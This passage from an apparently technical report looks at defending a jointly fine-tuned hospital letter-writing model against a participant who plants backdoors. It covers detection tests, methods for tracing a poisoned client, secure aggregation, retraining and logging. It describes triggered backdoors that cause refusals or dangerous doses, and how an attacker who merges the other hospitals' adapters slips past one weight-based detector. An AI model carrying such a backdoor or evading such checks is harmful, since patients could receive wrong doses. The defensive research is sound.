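The log-probability is averaged over the tokens in y. An adapter that has memorised y already gives it a high probability, so the example changes that probability little. Each receiver divides the sender's M(y) by its own and rejects the adapter if the ratio is below 0.1. For one real backdoor, the receiver's M(y) was 1.07 and the attacker's was −0.08, giving a ratio of −0.07.

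Each test alone missed 8% to 10% of the attacker's adapters in the main setting, but together they caught every one in all four settings. The share of triggered requests that the neighbours refused fell to at most 2.2%. CHORUS also rejected up to 4.7% of honest adapters. The honest participants' models predicted new text almost as well as if the participants had known from the start who the attacker was, but the run took three to four times as long.

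Biswas and colleagues tested only triggers that cause refusals. A backdoor that changes doses might not produce a fixed phrase to find. CHORUS also requires most receivers to be honest, and seven honest hospitals out of ten would be enough. But receivers must be able to see individual adapters, which secure aggregation would prevent.

In the same experiments, the weight-based backdoor detector of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues caught an attacker who ignored everyone else's adapters. When the attacker merged in the others' adapters, as an honest participant would, it caught none of the 22 adapters the attacker produced. The hospitals' finished adapter is also merged, so a clean result from that detector would be little evidence that the adapter has no backdoor.

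### Tracing a failure to a client

To find the client responsible for a failure, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, work backwards through saved updates. Someone first has to find an input x for which the model gives the attacker's output y. For each client i, the coordinator then calculates

sᵢ = −Σₜ αₜ ∇ℓ(x, y; wₜ) · Δᵢ,ₜ

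Here wₜ is the shared model in round t, Δᵢ,ₜ is the client's update, αₜ is the step size, and ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss on the bad output. The score estimates how much the client's updates made that output more likely. Suppose the gradient is (2, −1) and the step size is 1. An update of (−0.3, 0.1) scores 0.7, which means it pushed the model towards the bad output, while an update of (0.1, 0.1) scores −0.1, which means it pushed the model slightly away from it.

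An honest client can also score highly if y is common in its data, as a hospital with many clot patients would if y were a blood thinner. The coordinator therefore calculates a second score with the same output but an unrelated input. The honest hospital should score highly on both, while a malicious client should score highly mainly on x. The method groups clients with similar pairs of scores and flags the groups that fit the malicious pattern.

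Jia and colleagues tested this method on small classifiers of images and tweets, mostly with 100 clients, a fifth of them malicious. The method correctly labelled at least 95% of clients as malicious or honest in every main test. With updates saved from only ten rounds, it flagged all the malicious clients but also 3.8% of the honest ones. At that rate, the chance of wrongly flagging at least one of seven honest hospitals would be nearly one in four.

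Weak attacks were harder to trace. When malicious clients attacked in only a fifth of rounds, chosen at random, the method missed 35% of those clients, and the trigger still worked 20% of the time. That rate would be a serious failure if the trigger produced a dangerous dose.

For language models, Gill, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *ProToken*, trace an answer one token at a time. This works because federated averaging lets them split a calculation by client. If client i has weights θᵢ and a share ρᵢ, a neuron with input h computes

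θ · h = Σᵢ ρᵢ (θᵢ · h)

before any further processing. The method calculates what each client's version of the late layers would produce, weights this by its effect on the chosen token, and adds up the scores over the answer. It identified the right clients with 98.62% average accuracy across four model families and four subjects, including medicine, and with over 92% accuracy when there were 55 clients.

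Gill and colleagues planted triggers with fixed responses so that they would know the correct source, but an ordinary wrong dose may have no single source. The method also compares client models from one round, which all start from the same shared model. If a hospital planted a trigger in round 3, all ten models in round 10 might contain it. The hospitals should save the client models from every round and check the earlier ones too.

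Neither method can show whether a client meant to cause harm. A hospital with a high score might have unknowingly bought poisoned examples from a supplier. The auditor should treat the score as a reason to inspect that hospital's records, not as proof of misconduct.

### Opening the records only after a failure

Both methods need updates or models from individual clients, which secure aggregation hides. The scores of Jia and colleagues are additive, so the score of a summed update equals the sum of the hospitals' scores. A coordinator that saved only the sums can therefore still identify which rounds made the bad output more likely, but not which hospital was responsible.

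*VeilFL* (2026) adds some accountability to secure aggregation with anonymous clients. It links a client's confirmed faults to one another without naming the client, and permits identification only after a public log records a set number of those faults. But it only counts an update as a fault if it falls outside an announced size limit. Poisoned letters needn't cause such an update, so discovering a dangerous letter months later wouldn't reveal the client's identity.

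The hospitals already know one another's names, so they need only a way to reveal individual updates. They could build one from standard parts. In each round, every hospital would publish a commitment to its update and deposit an encrypted copy with the coordinator. The coordinator would check the commitments against the merged sum, as it would for a proved norm limit. If a deposited copy did not match its commitment, the mismatch would identify the hospital that sent it.

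A decryption key split among the ten hospitals would suit this case, with any five able to open the deposits together. The three hospitals that haven't been vouched for couldn't open them alone, and the other seven still could if two were unreachable. A program in trusted hardware could then calculate the scores and release only ten numbers. The combination would need its own security review before anyone relied on it.

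### Removing a client's influence

The surest way to remove a hospital's influence is to retrain from the base model without its data. Subtracting its saved updates from the finished adapter doesn't give the same result, because the other hospitals computed their later updates on a model that already included its contribution. If those later updates partly corrected an error the hospital had introduced, subtracting its updates would remove the error but leave the corrections.

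Jia and colleagues retrained one image classifier after tracing. They chose it because it was the case in which tracing had missed the most attackers. Retraining removes only the clients that have been identified, so the 10% of malicious clients that tracing missed remained. Attack success still fell from 17.4% to 5.6%, and accuracy rose slightly from 81.9% to 82.8%.

The hospitals could manage the computation for retraining. Ten passes over the remaining 90,000 records would take about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, or 30 hours on one GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations per second. But the second run adds to the privacy loss from the first, so a patient included in two runs at ε = 1 each has a combined ε of 2 by the simplest bound. The hospitals should reserve part of the privacy budget for one retraining.

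Federated unlearning is meant to approximate retraining with less work. Jia and colleagues point to FedRecover, which is designed to recover a clean model with less work from clients than training from scratch. The result is hard for an auditor to verify because the natural standard is the model that retraining would have produced, and anyone who has that model no longer needs the approximation.

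Testing the unlearned model can show that a known trigger has stopped working, but not that the hospital's other influence on the model is gone. Inspecting the weights can't show this either, since training on different datasets could in principle produce the same weights. A claim of complete removal therefore needs evidence of how the model was retrained or altered, such as an attested retraining run that read only the remaining hospitals' committed records. Without such evidence, the auditor should report only which behaviours have disappeared.

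### Keeping each contribution separate

Removal is simpler if the contributions never merge. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, give each data owner its own module, called an expert, inside a shared language model. The owner trains the expert beside a frozen public model, so that it learns to work with parts that every other owner also has. A router then selects a few experts for each token and combines their outputs:

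y = Σ softmax(r(x))ᵢ Mᵢ(x), over the selected experts

Here Mᵢ is an expert and r(x) contains the router's scores. Each owner trains its own expert and the part of the router that scores it. Deleting both removes the owner's data from the model without retraining.

The largest version had 37 billion parameters and combined a public expert with seven others for subjects such as news, code and mathematics. It averaged 52.4 on 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone. Removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news but hardly affected unrelated tasks.

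This design would also help the auditor trace a failure, even without saved updates. The auditor could repeat the same request with a different hospital's expert switched off each time. If the dangerous dose disappeared when one expert was off, the auditor would know to examine that expert first.

This approach would have drawbacks for the hospitals. Each expert module adds over 4 billion parameters, hundreds of times as many as a small adapter. The operator would also hold a separate module for each hospital, and a module can leak its training text. Shi and colleagues extracted 1.6% of sampled documents from a model trained only on the mathematics data, and 0.7% from the combined model. They recommend training the modules with differential privacy if the data are sensitive.

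Separate modules might also make backdoors stronger. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, averaging nearly eliminated a backdoor from one client in ten. A separate expert would keep its backdoor at full strength, and a malicious hospital might train its part of the router to select its expert whenever the trigger appears. The router also might not choose reliably between the hospitals' experts, because all ten hospitals write discharge letters, while the published experts cover different subjects. For now, a single merged adapter with saved updates seems the better choice.

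### What the hospitals should do and log

Suppose a doctor reports that the assistant wrote ten times the normal dose of a blood thinner. The contractor should first switch off the adapter, including any local copies, and return to the last approved version or stop the service. The doctors then need a list of every letter the failed version drafted so they can check the doses patients received.

Next, the auditor should repeat the request on the base model, the audited assistant and the version that was in service. If the base model makes the same mistake, the hospitals' records need not be the cause. If only the version in service makes it, the contractor probably changed something. If the audited assistant makes it but the base model doesn't, the auditor should investigate the fine-tuning.

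| Failure | Response | Before returning to service |
|---|---|---|
| More harmful answers in general | Train the merged adapter on proper refusals | Test new harmful requests and legitimate medical questions |
| A trigger causes harm | Trace it, inspect the suspected records and retrain without them | Test the trigger and variants of it |
| Dangerous doses without a known trigger | Have each hospital search its letters for the same error, then retrain on corrected records | Repeat the dose test with 3,000 new letters |
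| The service differs from the audited version | Restore the audited version | Confirm the digests, instructions and filters |

If tracing fails, the company can retrain with only the seven known hospitals. That would discard 30% of the records and still wouldn't protect against a poisoned supplier the seven share. A repaired or retrained adapter needs a new audit.

The hospitals should agree to keep the following before the first round of training:

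- The base model, training program, settings and random seeds, with their digests.
- Each hospital's exact dataset, stored at that hospital, with a record of any outside supplier or rewriting service.
- The shared adapter after every round, the list of participants and the weight each one received.
- Every hospital's update, or a commitment and an encrypted deposit if they use secure aggregation.
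- Screening alarms, exclusions and repairs, including the data used for each repair.
- The privacy budget spent so far and the amount reserved for retraining.
- The adapter, instructions and filters in service at any time, and which version drafted each letter.
- The evidence needed to open the deposits, who may approve it, and when the hospitals will delete them.

The updates take up little space. With 10 million trained parameters at two bytes each, ten hospitals would produce about 2 gigabytes over ten rounds. Keeping them goes against McMahan and colleagues' advice to discard updates after use, so the agreement should state why they are kept and set a deletion date.
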